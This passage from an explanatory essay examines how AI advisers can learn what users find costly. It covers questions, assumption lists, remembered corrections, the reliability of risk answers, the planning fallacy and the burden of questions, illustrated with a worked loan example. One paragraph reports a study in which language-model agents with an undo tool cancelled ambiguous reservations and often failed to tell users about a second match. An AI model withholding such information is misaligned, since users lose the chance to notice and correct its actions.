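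Finally, the user must notice the problem and mention it. With $q = 1$, proposing overtime has an expected total of 2.65, compared with 3.25 for asking. Each person who should object but stays silent bears a cost of 9 instead of 3, so the advantage disappears once a quarter of those who should object stay silent. Users do not always spot a faulty plan. *Is That Clear?* (2026) studies this problem by planting mistakes in an assistant's responses.

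### Putting the assumptions beside the plan

The adviser can make objections more likely by stating its assumptions. When it proposes refinancing, it could add, "This assumes that you could live with a monthly payment that might rise." Risk-averse applicants then know what to check. If they object to that assumption, the adviser also learns why, whereas a bare "no" might have been about the fees.

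*AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) applies this to programs written by language models. In one example, a developer asks for a login system without saying how to store passwords, and the model picks an outdated method. The tool lists that choice beside the code. When the developer changes it to a stronger method, the tool rewrites only the part of the program that depends on it. Wu contrasts this with asking clarifying questions, which requires anticipating what might matter. The tool lists decisions the model has already made, and the developer doesn't have to answer anything before seeing a result.

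This helps the applicant with the medical bills. Every plan to cut spending assumes that the applicant can spend less. The adviser can state that assumption without any idea why it might be false, and the applicant can correct it without disclosing the illness.

Models are still not very good at listing what they have assumed. On 180 programming tasks with 676 known assumptions, the best open-source setup scored 0.66 on a scale where 1 means finding every assumption and listing no false ones. A complete list could also be as tiring as a questionnaire. As with questions, the adviser should limit the list, stating only the assumptions that would change the plan if they were false.

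### Remembering corrections

An adviser that forgets corrections can repeat options the user has already rejected. Viappiani and colleagues illustrate this with the student's search for housing. The system offers a furnished room for 400 francs a month, and she asks for something unfurnished. It offers an unfurnished apartment for 600, and she asks to be within ten minutes of the university. It offers one seven minutes away for 800, and she asks for something cheaper. It then returns to the apartment for 600, which is too far away. A system that kept all her requests would have found the unfurnished studio for 600 francs, five minutes from the university. In one user evaluation that Chen and Pu cite, remembering earlier corrections reduced the number of rounds by up to 34%.

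Remembering a user's corrections seems safe within a single conversation. Kim and colleagues found a genuine reversal of preference in only 4 of their 75 conversations, which lasted about 15 minutes each. Remembering corrections for months is riskier. An applicant who turned down overtime while caring for a new baby may have free evenings two years later. If the adviser never proposes overtime again, the applicant won't be prompted to correct the outdated preference.

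The adviser can reduce this risk by presenting remembered costs as assumptions too: "Last time you had no room for extra shifts. Is that still true?" In *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026), three people saw the profiles a system had learned of how they liked to be consulted. All three preferred a single profile that carried over between tasks and that they could adjust. The sample is tiny and the profiles weren't about costs, but the result suggests that people may accept being remembered if they can edit the record.

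### Silence is not consent

Critics object that this policy treats silence as agreement. A user may say nothing because they missed the problem, didn't want to argue, or thought there was no other plan.

Supporters can accept all of this and reply that making a recommendation doesn't depend on treating silence as consent. Nothing happens to an applicant who ignores a proposal to work overtime, because they would have to do the work themselves and can decline at any point. This reply is convincing for advice, but it fails when the assistant carries out the plan itself.

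*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) proposes a stricter standard for that case. Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight, and the search returns two matching reservations. The agent may cancel one if it has checked that only that one fits, if the user has said which one they mean, or if it tells the user about the second reservation while the cancellation can still be undone. Under this standard, silence counts as approval only if the user knew what they could object to and still had time to object.

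Making an action reversible doesn't ensure the agent will tell the user. Zhao and colleagues gave 13 older models a tool for undoing their actions, and models that had previously held back became more willing to act. Twelve of the 13 acted when the search reported a second match, and 11 of those 12 told the user about it in at most half the runs in which they acted.

An adviser can also learn something from silence without treating it as a "yes". If half of risk-averse applicants would speak up about refinancing, silence lowers the probability that an applicant is risk-averse from 25% to about 14%. That is low enough for an assistant to keep drafting the plan, but it should ask whether the applicant could live with a higher payment before signing a variable-rate agreement on their behalf.

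## Whether people can say what they find costly

Asking questions, offering menus and inviting corrections all rely on users to report what they find costly, in words or through their choices. These policies help an assistant less if those reports are wrong.

In the loan example, asking whether the applicant is short of time is worth 2.50 if everyone answers correctly. A wrong answer does the same harm as picking the wrong plan from a menu of overtime and spending cuts, so if a share $\varepsilon$ of each group answers wrongly, the question is worth

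$$2.50 - (0.40 \times 7 + 0.35 \times 7 + 0.25 \times 1)\,\varepsilon = 2.50 - 5.5\,\varepsilon.$$

If one answer in five is wrong, the value falls to 1.40. That may still justify asking, but 15% of all applicants now receive a plan that costs them 9.

If people's mistakes are random, the adviser could ask the same question in three ways and take the majority answer, which would cut an error rate of 20% to about 10% and raise the value to about 1.9. This would not help an applicant who sincerely but wrongly believes that they have time to spare.

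### How steady answers about risk are

Researchers have measured how consistent people's answers are over time more thoroughly for financial risk than for any other kind of cost. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) used a US survey that interviewed the same households in 2007 and 2009. Both times, people picked one of four statements about the financial risk they would take, from "substantial" to none. In 3,712 households the same person answered both times, and 41% of these people chose a different statement in 2009. Most of those who changed moved by only one level. The *retest reliability*, or how closely the same person's two answers agree, was 0.47 on a scale where 1 means that the order of people from most to least willing to take risks stays the same.

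The financial crisis came between the two interviews, so some people had good reason to change their minds. But the average answer barely changed, and a study in Basel and Berlin found similar instability without a crisis. After six months, 36% of its 171 participants changed their answers by at least two points on a scale from 0 to 10.

Bakshi and colleagues then tested how these changes affect advice. They described 800 of the American households to seven language models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and asked what share of each household's financial assets should be in stocks. Each model received each household's age, education, income and wealth twice, once with the 2007 answer about risk and once with the 2009 answer. Where the answer had changed, the recommended share moved by 24 to 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Repeating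 an identical prompt moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Across all the households, including those whose answer stayed the same, the share moved by an average of 10 to 16 points. The average was about 20 points for people under 40 and 10 for those aged 60 and over, partly because younger people changed their answers more often.

The language models relied heavily on what clients said about risk, so a client who ticked the neighbouring box on a different day could have received a very different portfolio. The Canadian advisers whom Foerster and colleagues studied had the opposite fault and made little use of what their clients told them about risk.

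### How far to follow one answer

In the loan example, a 20% error rate makes the question less useful but doesn't change how the adviser should use the answer. Spending cuts are still the best plan for people who say they are short of time. By contrast, an adviser can change the share of a portfolio held in stocks by any amount, and so can make a smaller change when the answer is unreliable.

Bakshi and colleagues calculate how much less from classical test theory, the standard statistical account of measurement error. It treats an answer $x$ as the person's true attitude plus random noise. The best estimate of the attitude is

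$$\hat{t} = m + \lambda\,(x - m), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\rho - R^2}{1 - R^2},$$

where $m$ is the answer that the person's other circumstances would predict, $\rho$ is the retest reliability, and $R^2$ is the share of the variation in answers that those circumstances explain. In the American data, $\rho$ is 0.47 and $R^2$ is 0.21, so

$$\lambda = \frac{0.47 - 0.21}{1 - 0.21} \approx 0.33.$$

If someone's age and finances predict that they will choose level 2 but they choose level 3, the adviser should count a third of the difference, which makes the best estimate of their attitude about 2.33.

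The models seem to have given the answer nearly full weight. Bakshi and colleagues added a note to some prompts saying that answers to this question were very reliable. Five of the models responded to the answer almost exactly as strongly without the note as with it. Without the note, Claude Haiku 5.5 responded 89% as strongly and Claude Sonnet 5.5 responded 77% as strongly, while the formula calls for 33%. On this measure, the models' recommendations moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as they should have.

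That estimate assumes that the note brought out each model's full response to a client's attitude, which nobody can check. It also depends on how reliable the answers are. If their reliability were 0.8, which is higher than in any retest of a single risk question that the researchers know of, Claude Sonnet 5.5 would have been about right and the other six models would have overreacted by 30% to 50%.

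A developer could tell the model that the answers are unreliable. Bakshi and colleagues tested this with a note saying that about four people in ten choose a different statement two years later. For six of the seven models, the note reduced the difference between the shares recommended for a household's two answers by 4 to 9 points. But the models relied more on the client's age instead, and they moved all clients towards a middling portfolio. They advised clients who had said they would take no financial risk to hold 22% of their assets in stocks, compared with 4% without the note. The formula would have moved each client towards what their own circumstances predicted, and would have changed the average recommendation by only about 2 points.

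Asking more questions didn't necessarily help either. When the researchers added answers to three questions about specific investments, most models' advice became steadier, but it also varied less between clients and became more cautious, with 6 to 12 percentage points less in stocks. In theory, averaging the answers to three equally reliable questions about the same attitude would raise reliability from 0.47 to 0.73. Questions about specific products don't all measure the same attitude, because the answers also depend on what people think of each product.

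### Errors and changes of mind

The formula treats every changed answer as noise, but some people really become more cautious, and their advisers should adjust their advice accordingly. Bakshi and colleagues estimate how much of the change is noise by comparing the two-year reliability of 0.47 with reliabilities of 0.57 to 0.68 over six months, when attitudes have had less time to shift. They conclude that noise accounts for 60% to 80% of the variation in how answers changed between 2007 and 2009, and that real changes account for the rest.

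*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used the same idea on a much larger scale, with 358 measures of risk preference and 579,114 respondents. Careless answering lowers the agreement between two answers however soon the second one comes, and real change lowers it further as time passes. Both patterns appeared in people's descriptions of themselves. An adviser can therefore reasonably average answers given a few weeks apart, but should give an answer from ten years ago much less weight.

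Some variation in people's choices reflects real but temporary changes in motivation. In *Day-to-day fluctuations in motivation drive effort-based decision-making*, Hewitt, Norbury and colleagues (2025) had 129 adults play a phone game over two weeks. Players chose between an easy route with few coins and a harder route that had more coins but required pressing a button faster. Their choices were fairly consistent, with an average reliability of 0.78 between any two sessions. But people chose harder routes on days when they felt more motivated, and motivation tended to be higher from Thursday to Sunday than earlier in the week.

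An honest answer about what someone can manage can be accurate for one plan and misleading for another. An applicant who says on a good day that they could manage extra shifts may be reporting exactly how they feel. The adviser needs to know that feeling if the plan lasts one evening, but should disregard it if the plan lasts six months. For a plan that will fill many weeks, the adviser should ask about a typical week.

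Statistical methods can estimate how many changed answers are mistakes, but not which ones. Bakshi and colleagues tested whether the adviser could identify them by asking. They gave the models 200 of the households, each with its 2007 answer on file and a new answer one level away. In some conversations, the adviser asked whether the difference reflected a deliberate change, a misunderstanding or uncertainty. In one script, the client replied that they had picked the wrong statement, and in another that they had reconsidered.

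Without the follow-up question, the models could not tell these clients apart and moved the recommended share by 33.5 points on average for both. The warning about noise reduced the unwanted movement to 17.8 points but also removed about half of the response to a deliberate change. The follow-up question reduced the unwanted movement to 1.9 points and slightly strengthened the response to a deliberate change.

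The scripted clients always knew why their answer had changed and said so clearly, but real clients may not know, or may defend whatever they said last. The adviser also had an earlier answer to compare with the new one. With a first-time client, it would need some other reason to doubt the answer, such as a conflict with the client's circumstances.

### Willingness and capacity

An adviser needs to know more than a client's answer about risk, even if that answer is perfectly reliable. Rules on financial advice distinguish a client's willingness to take risks from their capacity to bear losses, which depends on things like income, savings and how soon they will need the money. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, found that language models rely on willingness and largely neglect capacity.

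Researchers invented 1,000 clients whose age, income, savings, debts and stated risk tolerance varied almost independently, and asked four older OpenAI models to build a portfolio for each. They then fitted simple statistical models to predict the recommendations from the clients' details. Stated risk tolerance had 88% of the weight in predicting GPT-4o's allocation to stocks and 55% in predicting GPT-5.4's. Income had little weight. Requiring the OpenAI models to search the web first changed both percentages only slightly.

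There is no agreed correct portfolio for each client, so the study can't show that any particular recommendation was wrong. Ross and Lo also cite earlier work that found the same pattern and considered it broadly appropriate. They reply that the right rule, whatever it is, shouldn't depend on only one answer on a form. This seems right for clients at the extremes. For example, a client who enjoys risk but needs the money for next year's rent should not have most of it in stocks.

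The same distinction applies to the refused applicant. Someone may be comfortable with a variable interest rate and still be unable to make the payment if it rises. Their willingness to take that risk is part of their cost function, but their ability to pay is closer to a hard limit. Better questions about how they feel won't reveal that limit, but their income and debts might, and a lender usually has those on file.

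### Recording the wrong preference

Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, studied what happens when an adviser asks about a client's preferences and misunderstands them. They recruited 64 people at a university and asked each to play an investor from a written description. A small language model interviewed the participants about their preferences, then discussed four stocks with them, one at a time. The participants ranked the stocks, and the researchers scored each ranking against a financial expert's ranking for the same investor. A score of 1 meant the same order, 0 meant no relation and a negative score meant the order tended to be reversed.

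Participants scored 0.11 on average when the model had no information about the investor, 0.48 when it had correctly recorded more than half of the investor's preferences, and −0.23 when it had correctly recorded half or fewer. The negative score means that their rankings tended to favour the stocks that suited the investor least.

In the interviews, some participants confused growth stocks with value stocks, and the model sometimes recorded preferences that nobody had stated. The model did worst with an investor who liked risk and looked for undervalued companies, capturing 53% of that person's preferences, while a human expert captured 89%. Some of the gap between good and bad interviews may therefore be due to a harder investor profile. Because participants were reporting an invented person's preferences, the experiment tests whether people can communicate preferences, not whether they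 know their own.

The participants gave the personalised adviser and the uninformed one similar ratings on nearly every question, including how well each understood their needs. This is a problem for an assistant that proposes a plan and waits for objections, because people who can't describe what they want in an unfamiliar field may also fail to notice when advice doesn't suit them.

### Predicting time and effort

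People who state their attitude to risk are describing how they feel now, but to say how burdensome overtime would be, they have to predict how they would feel working it. Such predictions can be wrong. For example, people often expect their own project to go to plan even though they know that most similar projects have run late, a tendency called the *planning fallacy*.

For *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 students when they would finish their theses. On average the students predicted 34 days, and those who finished took 56. Only 30% finished by their best estimate, and fewer than half finished even by the date they had predicted if everything went as badly as possible.

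Still, the students who expected to take longest generally did, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. An adviser who knew about the bias could add time to everyone's estimate and still learn a lot from how the estimates differed.

Underestimates also do no harm when one plan is much easier than another. Suppose applicants underestimate the burden of overtime by 39%, as the students did with their theses. Someone short of time would rate overtime at 5.5 instead of 9, and would still prefer spending cuts at 2. The bias matters when plans are close in difficulty. If the true burden were 4 for overtime and 3 for spending cuts, an applicant would rate overtime at about 2.4 and wrongly choose it.

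In another of the studies, students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish a task. They talked almost entirely about their plans, and only 7% of their remarks concerned past experience. The researchers then tried to get another 123 students to use that experience. Recalling how close to the deadline they usually finished made no difference. Students who also had to describe how they might finish the new assignment at their usual time predicted an average of 7.0 days and took 7.0, while the control group predicted 5.5 and took 6.8. But the individual predictions were no more accurate. As many were now too long as had been too short, and the typical error was still about two days.

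An adviser looking from outside may not predict better than the applicant. Buehler and colleagues found that observers were less optimistic than the people doing the tasks, but overestimated how long they would take. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found that observers were too optimistic on a website where users bet play money on one another's goals. In 6,150 markets on questions such as whether someone would finish a thesis draft by Friday, people succeeded 4.4 percentage points less often than the final prices implied. The prices were too optimistic even when the person concerned never placed a bet. Much of the correction came late, and 38% of the movement towards the right answer came from people betting on their own goals. Lowering the forecasts by a standard amount improved them by only 1.5%, because the crowd couldn't tell who would succeed. People may therefore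 be the best available source on themselves, even if they are biased.

People don't always underestimate how much time and effort a task will take. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 2,691 people on tasks that take less than five minutes, such as simple arithmetic. On average, people predicted that working alone would take 99 seconds, and it took 94. They predicted an effort of 2.66 on a seven-point scale, and those who did the work rated it 2.36. But people expected an AI chatbot to save them 56 seconds, and it saved 7.5. Different people made the predictions and did the tasks, so these results compare group averages, not each person's prediction with their own result.

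Surgeons show a similar pattern. *The Planning Fallacy in the Orthopedic Operating Room* (Katt, Tawfik and colleagues, 2021) reports that nine surgeons underestimated the total time their patients would spend in the room by 17%, but didn't underestimate how long they would be operating. Plausibly, people can predict familiar work that they do themselves, but misjudge waiting, interruptions and unfamiliar tools. If so, a loan applicant who has worked overtime before can probably say how tiring it is, but may have little idea how long refinancing a debt takes.

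Timing also affects how effort feels. In *Taking the path of least resistance now, but not later*, Johnson and Most (2022) asked people how much a $20 reward was worth to them if they had to do mental work for it immediately, the next day or a month later. The sooner the work was, the more it reduced the reward's value. Someone who agrees in March to start overtime in April may therefore find it more burdensome in April than it seemed in March. An assistant might get a more realistic answer by asking, "Could you start tonight?"

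Few studies have tested whether people's dislike of effort stays the same over time. In *Moderate Stability among Delay, Probability, and Effort Discounting in Humans*, Escobar, Morales-Chainé and colleagues (2023) had 23 students choose, on three occasions, between imaginary rewards for shorter and longer walks. The students' average dislike of effort was similar each time, but the sample is tiny, and an average can stay steady even when individuals change.

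Dislike of effort is also probably not a single trait that an adviser could measure once. *Is it cognitive effort you measure?* examined two common tests of people's willingness to do mental work. In one, people chose between easier and harder memory tasks for different pay, and their choices had a reliability of about 0.80. The other, which measured whether people avoided the more demanding of two decks of cards, had a reliability of 0.54. People's results on one test didn't predict their results on the other. An adviser who wants to know how someone would feel about overtime should therefore ask about overtime rather than about hard work in general.

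### Preferences that people construct while answering

All of this assumes that the applicant has a settled cost for each plan, and that the difficulty is finding out what it is. Psychologists including Paul Slovic, John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson have argued that people often have no such preference. They construct one when asked, and the result depends partly on how the question directs their attention.

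The classic evidence is the *preference reversal*, which Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic demonstrated in 1971. They offered people a bet with a good chance of a modest win and another with a small chance of a large win. Many people chose the first bet but put a higher price on the second. People seem to focus on the chance of winning when they choose and on the amount when they name a price. An applicant could likewise choose overtime over spending cuts, yet say they would pay more to avoid overtime. An adviser that asked only one of these questions would miss the inconsistency and think it knew which plan was easier.

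*An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* points out that much research on risk assumes the method of asking makes no difference. It cites 0.5 as the lowest acceptable correlation between two measures of the same thing. Bagaïni and colleagues found correlations of about 0.1 or less between people's descriptions of their attitude to risk, their reports of risky behaviour and their choices between gambles. Random error accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed, so carelessness can't be the main reason for the low correlations.

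One would expect this if people constructed their preferences, but it doesn't prove that they do. The methods may measure different things. For example, how often someone drives dangerously depends on whether they have a car, and choosing between gambles takes some arithmetic.

There is also evidence that some preferences don't depend on how they are measured. *Time preferences are reliable across time-horizons and verbal versus experiential tasks* found a correlation of 0.79 between people's choices about delays described in words and their choices about delays they had learned from experience. People also agree with their own answers from months earlier more closely than would be likely if they built every preference from nothing.

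People probably form their preferences while answering when the choice is unfamiliar and the options are close. The applicant with medical bills would find spending cuts hard however the question was worded. But someone who has never considered refinancing may have no fixed view on whether it is worse than a few Saturday shifts, and their preferences may not be definite enough to determine which plan is best for them. If an applicant reverses their ranking of the plans when the question is asked differently, the adviser has no good reason to trust either ranking and should show them both plans.

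### Which kind of question to ask

An adviser can ask for a rating, a ranking, a choice between plans or an account of past behaviour. Most of the figures below come from Bagaïni and colleagues' work on risk. The figure for effort comes from the phone game and the memory tasks, and isn't strictly comparable with the others because it isn't adjusted for real changes.

| Format | Example | Reliability | Main weakness |
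|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | "How hard would extra shifts be, from 0 to 10?" | 0.61 | People may use the scale differently |
| Ranking | "Put these changes in order of difficulty." | No figure | Doesn't show how hard a change is, or whether it is possible |
| Choice | "Would you rather work on Saturdays or spend $150 less a month?" | 0.25 for gambles, about 0.8 for effort | Depends on imagining both options accurately |
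| Past behaviour | "How often did you work overtime last year?" | 0.60 | Depends on opportunity as well as willingness |

Economists have often preferred choices to ratings because choices can have real consequences, so the low reliability of choices between gambles is surprising. One explanation from Bagaïni and colleagues is that people base ratings on many remembered occasions, while a test with gambles records their behaviour in a few artificial situations. The low reliability is a concern for systems such as PEAR, which learn about users entirely from their choices between plans. But these plans are more concrete than gambles, and people were much more consistent in the effort experiments, where they chose between tasks they had tried. Choices should be most useful when applicants have some experience of what each plan involves.

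The units of a question can also affect how reliably people answer it. In *Designing and Validating a Novel Method for Assessing Delay Discounting*, 97 people answered questions about waiting for rewards, sometimes by selecting a length of time and sometimes an amount of money. Their answers had a reliability of 0.66 in time and 0.41 in money. An adviser may therefore do better to ask how many hours someone could spare than how much they would pay to keep their evenings free.

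People's answers can be consistent and still predict their behaviour poorly. In *Time-Preference Tests Fail to Predict Behavior Related to Self-control*, Arfer and Luhmann (2017) gave 181 people several tests of patience. The tests were fairly reliable over a month and agreed with one another, but failed to predict the behaviour they were supposed to explain.

Questions about past behaviour don't require people to predict, but the reliability of these questions varies widely. Bagaïni and colleagues estimate it at 0.91 for questions about smoking and 0.18 for questions about ethical risks. The answers can also be ambiguous, because an applicant who worked no overtime last year may have disliked the idea or may never have had the chance. *Belief in optimism might be more problematic than actual optimism* describes evidence that people underestimate how long future tasks will take because they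 remember past ones as shorter than they were, and that correcting the memory makes predictions more accurate. Buehler and colleagues instead attribute the underestimates to people ignoring their memories. If faulty memories are to blame, an adviser should look at last year's payslips and bank statements with the applicant before asking what they could manage.

Language models can learn from records of past choices, at least in simulations. Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2026), in *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?*, showed models up to 125 investment choices made by simulated customers and asked the models to recommend new ones. The recommendations generally improved as the models saw more choices, but GPT-5 learned customers' general attitude to risk better than how much they minded disappointing outcomes. The simulated customers never made mistakes, so real records would be harder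 to learn from.

Since each question format fails differently, an adviser with time for only a few questions should vary the format. It could ask what the applicant can't do, offer a choice between two of the remaining plans, and compare that choice with what the applicant has done before. If someone picks overtime but has turned down every extra shift for a year, the adviser should ask why.

### Discounting what someone says

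If people's answers are unreliable, the best statistical estimate sometimes contradicts what a person has just said. Suppose only 5% of loan applicants are short of time, and one answer in five is wrong. Then only about 17% of those who say they are short of time really are. An adviser minimising expected cost would recommend overtime to someone who has just said they have no time for it.

Bakshi and colleagues object to this kind of reasoning on grounds of autonomy. People are entitled to decide how much risk to take, and an adviser that replaces their answer with what their age and income predict treats their decision as a measurement error. After the warning about noise, the models recommended 22% in stocks to people who had refused all risk. This corrected for careless answers, but it also overruled people who meant what they said, and one answer can't show which group a person belongs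 to.

The risk that an answer was careless is a stronger reason to check it than to override it. A defender of discounting could fairly argue that taking every answer literally doesn't respect people either, because it commits them to something they might have put differently the next day and most harms those who answer least consistently. But in Bakshi and colleagues' experiment, the follow-up question did better than the warning for both groups. It made the advice steadier by helping the adviser learn more about the client, without making it trust them less. An adviser that can't ask again should at least tell the client that it has adjusted their answer and let them reverse the change.

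Discounting what people say is hardest to justify when they state a hard limit. Suppose an applicant says they can't cut their spending, and the adviser knows that most people can. If the adviser believes a false claim, the applicant loses at most 1, because refinancing is nearly as good as cutting spending for people who are short of time, and everyone else prefers overtime. If the adviser rejects a true claim, it repeats the original mistake of telling someone with medical bills to spend less.

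## What questions cost the user and how they change the user's judgement

The loan calculations used a single number, $q$, for what are in practice several burdens. Answering a question takes time and mental effort, interrupts whatever the user was doing and may reveal private facts, and some users will give up before they get any advice. Researchers have measured some of these burdens much better than others. Answering questions also makes people more willing to accept the plan that follows, an effect that $q$ can't capture.

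### Time and mental effort

Simple questions take little time to answer. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020) had 53 online workers read about a product and then answer "yes", "no" or "not sure" to a system's questions until it found that product. An answer took 7.1 seconds on average, and 98% of participants said the questions were easy. They answered a median of seven questions per product, and about half said they were willing to answer six to ten. Ten questions would take just over a minute, which is a nuisance when choosing a restaurant but trivial compared with months of overtime. A loan adviser could therefore ask questions freely if time were the only drawback.

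Users' mistakes make the process longer. Although participants had just read the product's description, 17% of their answers contradicted it. The system replaced those answers with the correct ones. When the researchers ran the experiment again with 48 people and a system that used their answers uncorrected, the median number of questions rose from seven to 14. Unreliable answers therefore lead to more questions as well as worse recommendations.

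The quickest format isn't always the least tiring. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), a language model interviewed some people about what they wanted from a social media feed, while others filled in a structured form. The interview took longer but required about the same mental effort. People who used the form felt slightly more rushed (3.9 against 2.8 on a scale from 0 to 20) and slightly more frustrated (4.0 against 3.4), and they had more trouble working out what to say. All these ratings are low, so neither format was very demanding.

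Some people, though, find questions about themselves hard to answer. The neurodivergent participants in *Chasing Shadows* (2026) described producing data about themselves as slow, stressful and overwhelming. They wanted to answer truthfully, were afraid of getting it wrong, and got stuck. Broad questions and numerical ratings were particularly difficult. When a questionnaire repeated a question in different words, participants began to doubt their earlier answers and worry about why their answers didn't match. An assistant that asks the same thing three ways to reduce random errors could therefore heavily burden some users. They might find it easier to say whether they are free on Saturdays than to rate the burden of extra work from 0 to 10.

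### Interruption and poor questions

Microsoft's *Pattern 10A*, guidance for designers of AI products, warns that clarifying questions interrupt the user's flow and recommends asking them only when uncertainty exceeds a set threshold. This seems sensible, but how much an interruption burdens the user depends heavily on the question.

Zou, Sun and colleagues, in *Asking Clarifying Questions*, had 89 people search the web for information on topics such as the city of Bellevue, Washington. Some saw no questions, while others saw questions that the researchers had sorted by quality in advance. A good question was "Which Bellevue are you interested in?", followed by a list, and a poor one was what the searcher wanted to know about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York.

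| Questions shown | Length of session | Relevant results found per minute | Satisfaction (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67 seconds | 1.7 | 3.33 |
| Only poor ones | 69 seconds | 1.9 | 3.00 |
| Only good ones | 90 seconds | 2.0 | 3.65 |
| One at every search, at least one of them good | 109 seconds | 1.4 | 3.32 |

People who saw only good questions were the most satisfied and found relevant results fastest. Those who saw a question at every search took longest and were about as satisfied as people who saw none. The study reports no significant difference in session time or satisfaction, so the table is better evidence for the pattern than for the size of any gap. *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (2023), another large user study, found a similar pattern. Good questions improved people's searches and satisfaction, while poor and even middling ones did harm, so people might have been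 better off with no questions.

An assistant can partly recover from a poor question. In sessions where a good question followed a poor one, searchers responded to 61% of questions, compared with 12% where both were poor. But their satisfaction stayed low, at 3.04, compared with 3.33 where both were good.

Users welcome questions most when their request is plainly incomplete. In *A User Study on Clarifying Comparative Questions* (2022), 70% of participants found clarification useful for requests like "Which is better, Bali or Phuket?", which leave out what matters to the traveller. Questions are least useful when the user has already given the answer. This was true of 53% of the questions that agents asked in *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate computers for simulated users.

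Users can also miss questions that interrupt them too little. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, watched people ask language models about their own health. In an initial study, eight of ten participants preferred a version that asked questions for at least four turns before answering over one that answered immediately. One said the version that asked questions first was more like talking to a doctor. In the next study, the assistant gave long answers with its questions in the middle or at the end, and only one participant in ten answered any of them directly. The others often hadn't noticed the questions or thought they were optional, and one took them for "rhetorical questions to consider".

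The researchers then put questions in the main column and the best answer so far in a column beside it. They compared this design with an ordinary assistant in a randomised study of 130 people. Participants preferred the new design for its helpfulness, the relevance of its questions and how well it fitted their situation. They had no clear preference on ease, efficiency or which assistant they would use next time. The design changed both the layout and the questions, so the study can't show how much each contributed. It does suggest that people can value what questions achieve without being eager to answer more of them.

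### Disclosure and giving up

None of these studies measured how much people mind revealing something private, and an average burden of $q$ hides how much this varies from person to person. A lender's question about health would take most loan applicants a few seconds and not bother them otherwise, but it could be the most unpleasant part of the process for the applicant with the medical bills, who is the person the question would be meant to help.

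The adviser can make its questions less intrusive by asking only for what it needs. It needs to know that the applicant can't cut spending, but not why. "Which of these changes would be impossible for you?" lets the applicant say so without mentioning illness. This is better than asking about health and offering a button to decline, because if healthy people have no reason to decline, pressing the button reveals that someone is ill. People might be unable to cut spending for many reasons, so an applicant who says they can't reveals little about their health.

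When Zou and colleagues asked their shoppers why they had stopped answering, 77% said the system had found the product, 14% were tired and 7% thought the questions irrelevant. With the system that treated mistaken answers as correct, those figures were 38%, 34% and 22%. Fatigue therefore depended on whether people thought their answers were helping to find the product. The shoppers were paid to take part and had no real need for the product, so the percentages are a poor guide to how many loan applicants would leave.

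The loan example shows how many departures a question can afford. Suppose the loan is worth $V$ to every applicant, and a share $a$ of them leave when the adviser asks about time. Without the question, each applicant gains $V - 4.75$ on average from refinancing. With it, those who stay gain $V - 2.25$ and those who leave gain nothing. Ignoring the effort of answering, asking is better if

$$(1 - a)(V - 2.25) > V - 4.75, \quad \text{which means} \quad a < \frac{2.5}{V - 2.25}.$$

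If $V$ is 20, the question is worth asking as long as fewer than about 14% of applicants leave. If $V$ is 50, the limit is about 5%. High stakes normally justify more questions because a better plan is worth more. But they also make it worse to drive someone away, at least when even a badly fitting plan would have got them the loan. People presumably put up with more questions for something they badly want, which may offset the greater loss when someone leaves.

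### What people accept after answering

Questions can also affect how carefully a user reads the plan. In *Is That Clear?*, Chengbo Zheng and colleagues report an experiment with 180 people. Each person considered three of six everyday decisions, such as fitting a smart lock, finding an apartment or planning a trip to New York. Every decision had three parts, and each part combined a stated requirement with a preference that the request left open. For example, the lock had to be installed within a week, but participants could choose whether to fit it themselves or pay someone else.

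All participants sent the assistant a prewritten request. Half received a plan straight away. The other half first answered two questions about their preferences, which covered two of the three parts. Each question offered two options, with an advantage and a drawback listed for each.

Each participant saw three plans that the researchers had written in advance. One met every requirement, and the other two each broke one. Even the faulty plans followed the preferences participants had just stated. For example, someone who wanted to fit the lock themselves might get a plan for doing so in which the mounting bracket took two weeks to arrive. Participants could find the fault by checking the plan against the requirements, which stayed on screen throughout.

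| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the plan | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Plans accepted unchanged | 46% | 60% |
| Correct plans accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty plans accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty plans whose fault the participant named | 38% | 30% |
| Felt that the assistant understood what mattered (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
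| Felt a need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one in naming the fault. General trust in the assistant didn't differ significantly either, so the questions seem to have changed people's opinion of the particular plan rather than of the assistant.

Among people who had answered questions, 60% accepted a plan when its fault was in a part the questions had touched, compared with 43% when the fault was elsewhere. They named the fault in 23% of plans of the first kind and 37% of the second, a significant difference.

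Ordinary measures of burden would not have detected this. On average, participants rated the questions about 8 out of 10 for usefulness and only 2.8 out of 7 for extra effort. By their own account, they were not unusually careless either, since 143 of the 180 said they always or often compared options and checked details when using AI.

### Better fit or less checking

Some of the extra acceptance was justified. When the assistant hadn't asked about a preference, the plan followed one of the two options at random, so people who answered no questions had more to dislike. They asked for a change because of a preference in 19% of cases, compared with 11% among those who had answered questions. For faulty plans, the figures were 18% and about 11%. That difference could account for around half of the 13-point rise in acceptance of faulty plans, although one request could contain several kinds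 of complaint.

People also remained about as good at telling correct plans from faulty ones. They accepted correct plans more often than faulty ones, by 22 percentage points without questions and 24 points with them. After answering questions, they were more willing to accept both kinds. That helps if most plans are sound, but it can lead people to accept more bad plans if many are faulty.

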